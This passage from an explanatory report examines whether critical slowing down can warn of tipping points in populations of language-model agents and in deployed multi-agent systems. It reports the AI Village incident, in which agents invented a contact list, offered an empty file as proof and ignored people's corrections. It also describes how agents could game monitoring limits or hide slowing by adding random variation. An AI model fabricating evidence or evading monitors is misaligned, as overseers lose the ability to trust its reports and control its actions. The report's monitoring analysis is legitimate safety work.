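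A direct test is possible but would take many calls to the model. Estimating the recovery rate at β = 0.95 would take 1,000 rounds under Held and Kleinen's rule of 50 recovery times, which means ten million calls for 10,000 agents. In another theoretical result, *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives the same warning signs for a different model of coordinating agents, in which the autocorrelation of the agents' disagreement approaches 1 as coordination breaks down.

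### Groups that outgrow agreement

In these experiments, β depended on the model and group size. For most models it fell as the group grew, so a growing group could approach the threshold from above. Recovery time might then rise without a rise in variance, because a larger group also has less noise. Suppose a group grows from 100 to 1,000 agents while β falls from 1.5 to 1.1. By the same equations, the recovery time rises from 1.7 to 5.6 rounds but the variance stays at about 0.004, so an observer who waited for both to rise would miss the slowing.

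Groups also stop reaching unanimity long before β falls to 1. De Marzo and colleagues show that groups reach unanimity quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of N. Below that threshold, a stable majority remains, but only a very rare fluctuation would make the group unanimous. They estimate that β drops below the threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

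For 80 agents, the required β is about 2.2. The recovery rate is then 0.88, out of a maximum of 1, so a disturbed majority still recovers in little more than one round. Monitoring for slowing would therefore give no warning that the group was about to become too large to agree. The majority is as stable at that point as before, but it falls short of 100%.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested the same response on other models and instead defined the critical group size as the size at which β falls to 1. If β never falls that low as the group grows, there is no critical size. Itkin attributes the fall in β to a limit of perception, but De Marzo and colleagues found that models with a weak response to majorities could still identify them. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out the more common letter in lists of 501 letters 80% of the time, even though neither letter made up more than about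 60% of a list. It did better than GPT-4o, which follows majorities much more strongly.

A threshold calculated from measured responses can also be wrong for a small population. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a shared word. Their theory predicts consensus when 3π − 2φ is above 1, where π is the probability that a listener accepts a word already on its list and φ is the probability that it accepts a new one. For one model at its most random setting, π was about 0.3 and φ was almost zero, so 3π − 2φ was slightly below 1. Populations of up to 150 agents reached consensus anyway. The researchers point out that the threshold is sharp only in very large populations and that the two probabilities changed during each run.

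### Agreement from a shared bias

The pitchfork at β = 1 requires the two opinions to be interchangeable, and for language models they seldom are. De Marzo and colleagues found a strong preference for "yes" over "no", so they labelled the opinions with arbitrary letters and swapped the labels at random during each run.

Even a tiny bias shared by all agents removes the threshold. A bias h changes βm in the response to βm + h. If h is 0.01, an agent facing an evenly split population picks the favoured opinion 50.5% of the time. Recovery still slows as β rises, but it never takes more than about 13 rounds, and the share of agents holding one opinion grows smoothly. A trickle of immigrants had the same effect in the earlier population model.

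De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how large this bias is. Agents sat on a square grid, and each saw only the "yes" or "no" of its four nearest neighbours before choosing its own answer. The control parameter was the model's temperature, a setting that makes its replies more random. De Nobili summarised the replies with

ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2(h + Jk)

where P is the probability of the favoured answer and k is the number of neighbours who hold that answer minus the number who don't. J measures the influence of neighbours and h the shared bias.

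In a magnet on such a grid, fluctuations peak at the critical temperature. The usual measure, the susceptibility, is the number of agents times the variance of the majority's size, divided by the temperature. The peak susceptibility grows as the grid's side length to the power 1.75. Susceptibility also peaked for all three language models.

| Model | Temperature at the peak | Growth exponent | Neighbour influence J | Shared bias h |
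|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 0.2 | 1.75 | About 0 | Falls from 2.7 to almost 0 by temperature 0.3 |
| llama3.1 | 0.4–0.5 | 1.02 | 0.35 at the lowest temperature | 2.8 at the lowest temperature |
| mistral | 1.0–1.2 | 2.01 | 0.1–0.2 | 1.3 at temperature 0.4, falling slowly |

The exponent for phi4-mini matches the magnet's exactly, but its agents barely responded to their neighbours, so they could not have formed the large patches that cause the peak in a magnet. De Nobili calls the match a coincidence. The llama3.1 agents responded most to their neighbours, but their bias towards one answer was still eight times larger than that response. According to the fitted equation, an agent would give the favoured answer 94% of the time even if all four neighbours held the other one. The agents agreed at low temperatures mostly because they shared the same preference, and they disagreed at high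 temperatures because that preference faded. The peaks therefore mark a smooth change rather than a critical point.

Much of the mistral peak may come from pooling different runs. De Nobili swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half the runs to cancel the bias. On a 20-by-20 grid, m settled near 1 in one half of the runs and near −0.5 in the other, so the majority was twice as large in the first half. Pooling the two halves gives a variance of about 0.06 even if every run is steady. If the same gap held on the largest grid, with 1,225 agents, it would contribute about 64 to a peak of about 80. This contribution grows with the number of agents, and so with the square of the grid's side, which would explain an exponent of 2.01.

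Measuring autocorrelation could show that such a peak is not critical slowing down. If agents ignore their neighbours, a disturbance lasts only until the program asks each agent again, which takes about one round at any temperature. De Nobili leaves this measurement to future work. The results also depend on the wording of the prompt, and a strong bias was likely with the labels "yes" and "no". Neighbours might matter more with neutral labels.

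### A society with different values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, measured autocorrelation in a small society of GPT-4o agents that share the output of three factories. Every simulated day, each agent can send messages and then choose an action, such as working, exploring, giving resources away or attacking another agent. Each agent needs about one unit of resources a day, and the program removes any agent that runs out. The population can also grow.

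The researchers changed the agents' values by adding a short statement to their instructions. "Without benevolence" meant indifference to the needs of others, "without power" meant rejecting dominance in favour of equality, and "without tradition" meant preferring innovation to inherited practices. In the runs used to study stability, half the agents received the statement.

These runs started with 3 to 33 agents. Zhang and colleagues estimated the average daily change in population at each size. The change was zero at two sizes, a larger one that was stable and a smaller one below which the society tended to die out. The difference between the two sizes corresponds to the distance from the bottom of the bowl to the ridge. The last column of the table gives the recovery time each autocorrelation would imply for a system with a single recovery rate.

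| Condition | Distance between stable and unstable size | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |

The four societies rank in the same order on both measures, as critical slowing down would predict. If the measures were unrelated, the rankings would match only one time in 24, although the four pairs of numbers are not fully independent because both measures come from the same set of runs. Surprisingly, agents told to reject power had a more fragile society. Judging by the logs, these agents seem to have enforced equality so strictly that they had little incentive to expand.

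The experiment compares societies under different conditions rather than following one society towards collapse, so it cannot show whether autocorrelation would rise early enough to give warning. Zhang and colleagues calculated the autocorrelations only from runs that did not collapse, and they describe their use of tipping-point theory as an empirical diagnostic. In separate runs, they varied the share of agents with each value, and average population size sometimes changed sharply at intermediate shares. Slowly raising the share of agents with one value within a single run would test whether autocorrelation gives early warning.

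The ranking of the measured values also fits the theory better than their sizes do. Before a fold, the recovery rate should be proportional to the distance from the ridge. Removing tradition increased that distance by only 13%, but the implied recovery rate nearly tripled. If the autocorrelation from one day to the next is 0.958, the correlation across nine days should be about 0.68. The measured correlation had turned negative after eight to ten days, so a single recovery rate does not describe this society.

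### Does pooling the runs inflate the correlation?

The simulations lasted 50 or 100 days, so the implied baseline recovery time is longer than some of the runs. No single run was long enough to measure such slow recovery, but Zhang and colleagues combined many. They subtracted an average population from each day's population, then correlated each day's deviation with the next day's across all the runs. They do not specify whether they used one average for all runs or a separate one for each.

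A single average would inflate the correlation if societies settled at different sizes. Suppose one always has about 20 agents and another about 30. Measured from a shared average of 25, the first is always below and the second always above, so each day's deviation resembles the next even if both societies recover quickly. If lasting differences between runs make up a share s of the total variance, and the correlation within each run is r, then

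pooled correlation = s + (1 − s)r

Suppose r is 0.9 in all four conditions, which corresponds to a recovery time of about nine and a half days. Shares of 85% at baseline, 93% without benevolence, 89% without power and 58% without tradition would then reproduce the four published correlations exactly. So how much the runs differed from one another could explain all the differences between conditions, even if recovery were the same in each.

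These shares are invented and may be unrealistically large. The runs started from very different sizes, but that doesn't necessarily cause an error by itself. If every society is heading for the same stable size, a slow climb from 3 agents is slow recovery, and the correlation should include it. The error occurs when societies settle at different sizes, which could easily happen here because agents can merge factories and so change how much they produce.

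Measuring deviations from each run's own average would remove lasting differences between runs, but it would distort the correlations in short runs. The average of a short run lies partway up the initial climb, so early values fall below it and late values above it. The climb therefore makes values on neighbouring days positively correlated, which looks like persistence, and values further apart negatively correlated.

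Zhang and colleagues drew 5,320 pairs of successive days for each condition, but pairs from the same run are not independent, so the differences between conditions are less certain than they would be with 5,320 independent pairs. A better analysis would discard the first days, calculate the correlation within each run and treat the run as the unit of comparison. Better still, the researchers could remove three agents from a settled society, leave an identical copy alone and time how long the two take to become alike again. Unlike a lake, a simulation can be copied, so this experiment would need only a saved file and more calls to the model.

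### Committed minorities

A minority of agents that always promote an alternative can overturn a convention that a population has agreed on. The rest of the population switches if the minority exceeds a critical size, but a smaller minority has little lasting effect. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put this critical size at 25% of the population in experiments with people and at 2% to 67% in populations of language-model agents, depending on the model. The critical size also depends on which agents interact with each other.

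Whether recovery slows before a takeover depends on whether the minority grows gradually or joins all at once. In the majority-response model, a slowly growing minority weakens the old consensus until that consensus disappears at a fold bifurcation, so disturbances should take longer to fade as the fold approaches. If the whole minority joins at once, it acts like a step change in conditions, and the record before it joins contains no warning. Passaro and colleagues measured critical mass with the full minority present from the start, so their simulations do not show whether a gradual takeover could be detected in advance.

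### Can a self-feeding system collapse without slowing?

A language model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose diversity, as common phrases become more common and rare ones disappear. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that such systems collapse abruptly and without critical slowing down, so monitoring their diversity gives no advance warning.

In their model, a system chooses among N options, and p is the share of one option. Each generation amplifies the common options and then mixes in some fresh data, spread evenly over all of them:

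new p = (1 − b) · pᵃ/(sum of pᵃ over all options) + b/N

Here a is the strength of the amplification and b is the fraction of fresh data. An even spread over the options is stable when a(1 − b) is below 1. Above that threshold, one option abruptly takes over most of the total, and lowering a slightly does not reverse the change. The researchers found the same jump and hysteresis in a small neural network trained on its own output.

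But their proof of the threshold also shows that recovery slows as a approaches it. After each generation, a fraction a(1 − b) of any small unevenness remains. With b = 0.003, the recovery time is 1.4 generations at a = 0.5, about 9 at a = 0.9 and 77 at a = 0.99, and becomes infinite at the threshold. If random sampling keeps disturbing the shares, their lag-1 autocorrelation also approaches 1 as a nears the threshold.

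Truong and Truong show that the collapse is a jump. They infer that autocorrelation and variance give no warning of it, because they assume that only continuous transitions are preceded by critical slowing down. They make an exception for ecosystems that tip through a fold bifurcation, which they class as continuous, but a fold also ends in a jump, and recovery from disturbances still slows before it.

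The assumption holds for transitions like freezing, where the system can switch while its old state is still stable. Here the threshold is the point where the old state becomes unstable, so slowing must precede it. Truong and Truong also measured slowing just past the threshold, where the time to collapse is inversely proportional to the distance from it.

Measuring diversity instead of the individual shares would weaken the signal but not remove it. Their measure of diversity, entropy, is highest when all options are equally common, and near that point it falls with the square of the unevenness, so its autocorrelation is roughly the square of the shares' autocorrelation. If the shares have an autocorrelation of 0.9, entropy's is about 0.81, and both approach 1 at the threshold.

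There is still good reason to expect a missed alarm in practice, because the collapsed state already exists slightly below the threshold and a random fluctuation could tip the system early. In the neural network, both states were possible from about 97% of the threshold, where the formula gives a recovery time of 33 generations. Recovery there is already far slower than at a = 0.5, but the system could jump before anyone had enough generations of data to measure the slowdown.

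A system may also start beyond the threshold. In this model, a is 1 divided by the sampling temperature. Truong and Truong estimate that a(1 − b) was between 1.06 and 1.36 in a 2023 experiment on model collapse by Shumailov and colleagues. Diversity would then have been unstable from the first generation, with no earlier period in which recovery could slow. A fairer test of early warning would start at a temperature of 2, lower it slowly towards 1, and measure how many generations diversity takes to recover from a small loss.

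## Monitoring deployed populations of AI agents

A company whose AI agents work together would want a warning before they fail together. The simulated societies had fixed models and tasks, but deployed agents work under changing conditions, and their mistakes affect customers. A monitor based on critical slowing down would need agents that affect one another, a measurable quantity that returns to its usual value after a disturbance, and conditions that worsen gradually.

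Many deployments do not meet even the requirement that agents affect one another. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies and found that few deliberately connected their agents. In customer-facing systems, often only one agent was active at a time. The main exceptions were coding agents that split a job among helper agents, and office agents that interacted through shared documents and calendars.

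Suppose an insurer runs 1,000 agents that process claims and ask one another for information. When an answer is late, the waiting agent asks again, and the extra requests delay other answers. Let b be the average number of further delays that each delay causes about seven minutes later. This number rises with the workload because busy agents have less time to catch up. If b is 0.5, a burst of delays shrinks to 37% of its size in about ten minutes. If b reaches 1, delays no longer die out, and above 1 they multiply until the system jams. The same mathematics described the bank run, with withdrawals in place of delays.

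### What dense logs make possible

The sampling-error formula gives an error of about 14% in the variance for a record 100 times as long as the recovery time. The insurer can collect such a record in 17 hours, whereas the Atlantic overturning circulation would require 3,000 years of data if it takes 30 years to recover. The insurer can also log every request and reply, so its record need not have gaps to fill.

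This advantage shrinks because the agents' customers keep office hours. The mix of day and night in a 17-hour window changes as the window moves forward, so the indicators can rise and cause false alarms just because customers have started work. The insurer could avoid this by using only data from ten to eleven each morning, but an hour contains six recovery times, so collecting 100 would take 17 working days. The monitor would then miss a threshold that the agents approached within a week.

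More data can also make a false alarm more likely. Boettner and Boers found that this can happen when noise becomes more persistent. For the insurer, it could happen when a storm brings in similar claims for days. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do research, describes a manuscript produced with such agents' help. According to the manuscript's title, the same problem can arise in systems that increasingly amplify their own disturbances.

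Timing recovery directly, as researchers did with cyanobacteria, avoids much of this trouble. The insurer could run a copy of its agents on a test system, deliberately delay 50 answers and time how long the extra delays last. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest feeding a test system faults, such as missing agents, corrupted outputs and contradictory results, and measuring whether it contains, amplifies or recovers from them. Repeating the same small fault at rising workloads would show whether recovery slows. But Reid and colleagues warn that tests are usually much simpler than real deployments, so an insurer that relied on the copy alone could miss a loss of stability in its deployed agents.

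If the logs record which late answer led to which repeated request, the insurer can count b. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* proposes rising variance or autocorrelation as a warning for cases where nobody can directly measure how strongly the agents are coupled. Counting seems better when the logs allow it, because it measures the feedback directly and doesn't confuse it with persistent outside disturbances.

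### Updates that change every agent at once

A model update can change all 1,000 agents in minutes. Suppose the new version is quicker to repeat a question, and b jumps from 0.5 to 1.1. The system jams and the monitor gives no warning, as with the lake and its new sewage outlet.

A smaller jump can cause a false alarm. If an update raises b from 0.5 to 0.8 and it stays there, delays take about 31 minutes to fade instead of ten, and nothing worse happens. Because a 17-hour window fills gradually with data from after the update, the measured autocorrelation tends to climb for 17 hours, which looks like a steady approach to a threshold. The insurer can prevent this by starting a new window at each update.

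The insurer can also release the update in stages. If b would be 1.1 with every agent updated, and old and new agents mix freely, then b is 0.56 with a tenth of them updated, 0.65 with a quarter and 0.8 with half. The recovery time rises from 10 minutes before the update to 12, 16 and 31 minutes at these stages. A straight line fitted to b against the share of agents updated reaches 1 at 83%, so the insurer would know to stop at half. Releasing the update slowly creates the gradual change that the theory requires. The calculation fails if updated agents deal mostly with one another, because b is then close to 1.1 within their group from the start.

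In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how a network of limited agents might become generally intelligent. They think this could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks among the agents.

An attacker could also add a committed minority all at once, again with no slowing beforehand. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that takeovers by a group of critical size become more predictable as simulated populations grow from 100 to 10,000 agents. This predictability would help a defender, who could count the agents promoting the same alternative and compare that number with the critical size.

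### Shared models and moving baselines

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation r, the variance of the average error over N agents is proportional to

(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

For 1,000 agents, raising r from 0.01 to 0.02 nearly doubles this variance. r could rise like this if the insurer replaced two models with one. The higher variance would then be a false alarm, because recovery would not have changed. The autocorrelation would stay the same as long as the shared mistakes did not last.

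Shared mistakes can also cause missed alarms. One misleading document may push all 1,000 agents the same way at once, even if they recover quickly from small disturbances. Using a mix of models only partly helps. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

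The number of agents can be much larger than the number of independent measurements, partly because one person can own many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

Agents that keep notes from earlier tasks also change over time. Suppose the insurer's agents learn to reuse one another's answers. Outdated answers then stay in circulation longer, so errors take longer to fade. Recovery has slowed, but there may be no threshold nearby, as with the sea ice that melts without collapsing, so an alarm could be false.

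Resetting the baseline to allow for learning can hide a slow rise in autocorrelation. Suppose the alarm goes off when the autocorrelation is 0.1 above the previous week's value. If the autocorrelation rises by 0.02 a week, it can go from 0.5 to 0.9 in 20 weeks without triggering the alarm. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring agents against an internal baseline and regularly updating tests to match current conditions. An organisation that does both should also keep its old baselines.

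The insurer could also keep a small group of agents as a reference, as Paul Lake was for Peter Lake, by freezing their model and memories and giving them the same kind of work. If errors began to last longer in both groups, the work had probably changed. If errors lasted longer only among the agents that were still learning, those agents had changed.

### Variables missing from the logs

Reid and colleagues describe a failure from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Four agents were organising an event, and one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

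The disturbance here was a false belief that persisted because it was saved in a file. A monitor that tracked message counts or response times could easily have missed it. Similarly, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* reports that some bee colonies declined while their hive temperatures stayed steady.

A detailed log of agents' actions can still leave out how many agents it would take to tip the population. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent was told how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it. They also measured how a single agent responds by asking the model the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of those accounts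 sharing. From these responses, they calculated how many initial sharers a post would need to spread to at least half the network, and the results largely matched those of the full simulations.

The prediction worked only when it included how many accounts each agent followed. When 2 of the 10 accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. These two cases would look identical in a log that recorded only the percentage of accounts that had shared the post.

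Leaving out the number of accounts produced both kinds of error. For three of the posts, on networks with random links, the simplified prediction put the tipping point too low, which would cause false alarms. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, it predicted no tipping point, but in the simulations the post jumped to about 73% of the agents once 1.6% of them had shared it at the start.

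This method is an alternative to critical slowing down, which can't work here because the agents never take back a share, so there is no recovery time to measure. But the method needs many queries, roughly nine million for four posts, and it assumes that researchers know everything the agents respond to. Agents with memories or changing goals would need many more measurements.

Some variables are missing because other companies hold the data. When agents from several companies interact, each company normally has only its own logs, and Reid and colleagues find that nobody is in a position to monitor the whole population of agents on the open internet. If half of the further delays occur among other companies' agents, the insurer would estimate b as 0.45 when it is really 0.9, and would miss the approaching threshold.

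### Proposals for system-level monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking risk indicators in real time, such as a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group taking over resources, or the rate at which agents create new tools. When an indicator passes its limit, automatic "circuit breakers" would slow particular agents or, in an emergency, pause all non-essential activity. Reid and colleagues recommend similar circuit breakers and measuring how closely agents' actions move together. Neither proposal uses slowing recovery as an indicator.

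*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) classifies risks rather than monitoring them. It uses two scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a social welfare system, to identify dangers such as herding, tacit collusion and chaotic markets. It distinguishes sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout, from slow erosion, such as growing polarisation. Critical slowing down would be a poor general monitor for this range of risks, because a chaotic market can fail without it and a slow erosion may have no threshold.

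Direct indicators can respond soon after an abrupt change, but they may respond only once the trouble has begun. Critical slowing down could in principle provide a warning beforehand, so the two approaches could complement each other.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed limit, for example by spacing out their transactions. They recommend changing the limits and keeping them hidden from the agents. An indicator of slowing would need the same protection. Agents could hide slowing by adding random variation to their behavior, which would lower the measured autocorrelation just as measurement error does, although the extra variance might reveal this. Measuring how long agents take to recover from a deliberate disturbance should be harder to game, provided that they can't tell it from an ordinary one.

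### A trial of the method

A fair trial would need many populations, including some that never collapse. Researchers could simulate 400 copies of the insurer's system, each with 100 agents, and divide them as follows.

| Populations | What changes | How to count an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The workload rises slowly until the system jams | Correct, if it comes early enough |
| 50 | Nothing | False |
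| 50 | Delays from outside become more frequent | False |
| 50 | Delays from outside come in longer bursts | False |
| 50 | One update raises b to 0.8, where it stays | False |

The researchers would use separate pilot runs to find the threshold, as Dai and colleagues did with yeast. From the same runs, they would choose the window, the alarm limit and the shortest useful warning, perhaps an hour. They would then write the rule down, leave it unchanged, and keep it from the agents so that the agents could not game it.

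The rule should limit false alarms per run rather than per check. A monitor that made one independent check a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give about 18 false alarms a year. If the trial included 200 populations that never collapse, it could measure a false-alarm rate of 5% per run with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

The average number of delays is the simple baseline for comparison. If delays from outside stay constant, this average is proportional to 1/(1 − b), so it grows by a factor of 2.5 as b rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But the average also rises when outside delays become more frequent and b stays the same, while the autocorrelation does not. The researchers should test whether adding autocorrelation to the average improves the forecast, and whether either forecast is better than one based on b calculated directly from counts in the logs.

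Researchers should repeat the comparison with models and tasks that were not used to set the rule. Reid and colleagues describe one candidate, GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. The agents usually deplete it quickly, so the researchers would have to start with strict catch limits and relax them slowly to get a long enough record before the collapse.

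If each agent made 1,000 decisions, the main trial would take 40 million calls to a model, four or five times as many as Baumann and Starnini needed to measure their agents' responses. That is feasible with a small model like theirs.

No one seems to have published such a trial as of early December 2026. The closest work, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of artificial societies, did not test an alarm rule.

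Even a good result would need adjusting for the base rate, because half the populations in the trial collapse. If only one deployed population in 100 is approaching collapse, and a rule has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 14% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm might therefore justify testing recovery or delaying the next update, but probably not shutting the agents down.

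A further stage could test whether acting on the alarm helps. Researchers would reduce some populations' workload when the alarm went off and others' at random times. The Peter Lake experiment lacked this comparison.
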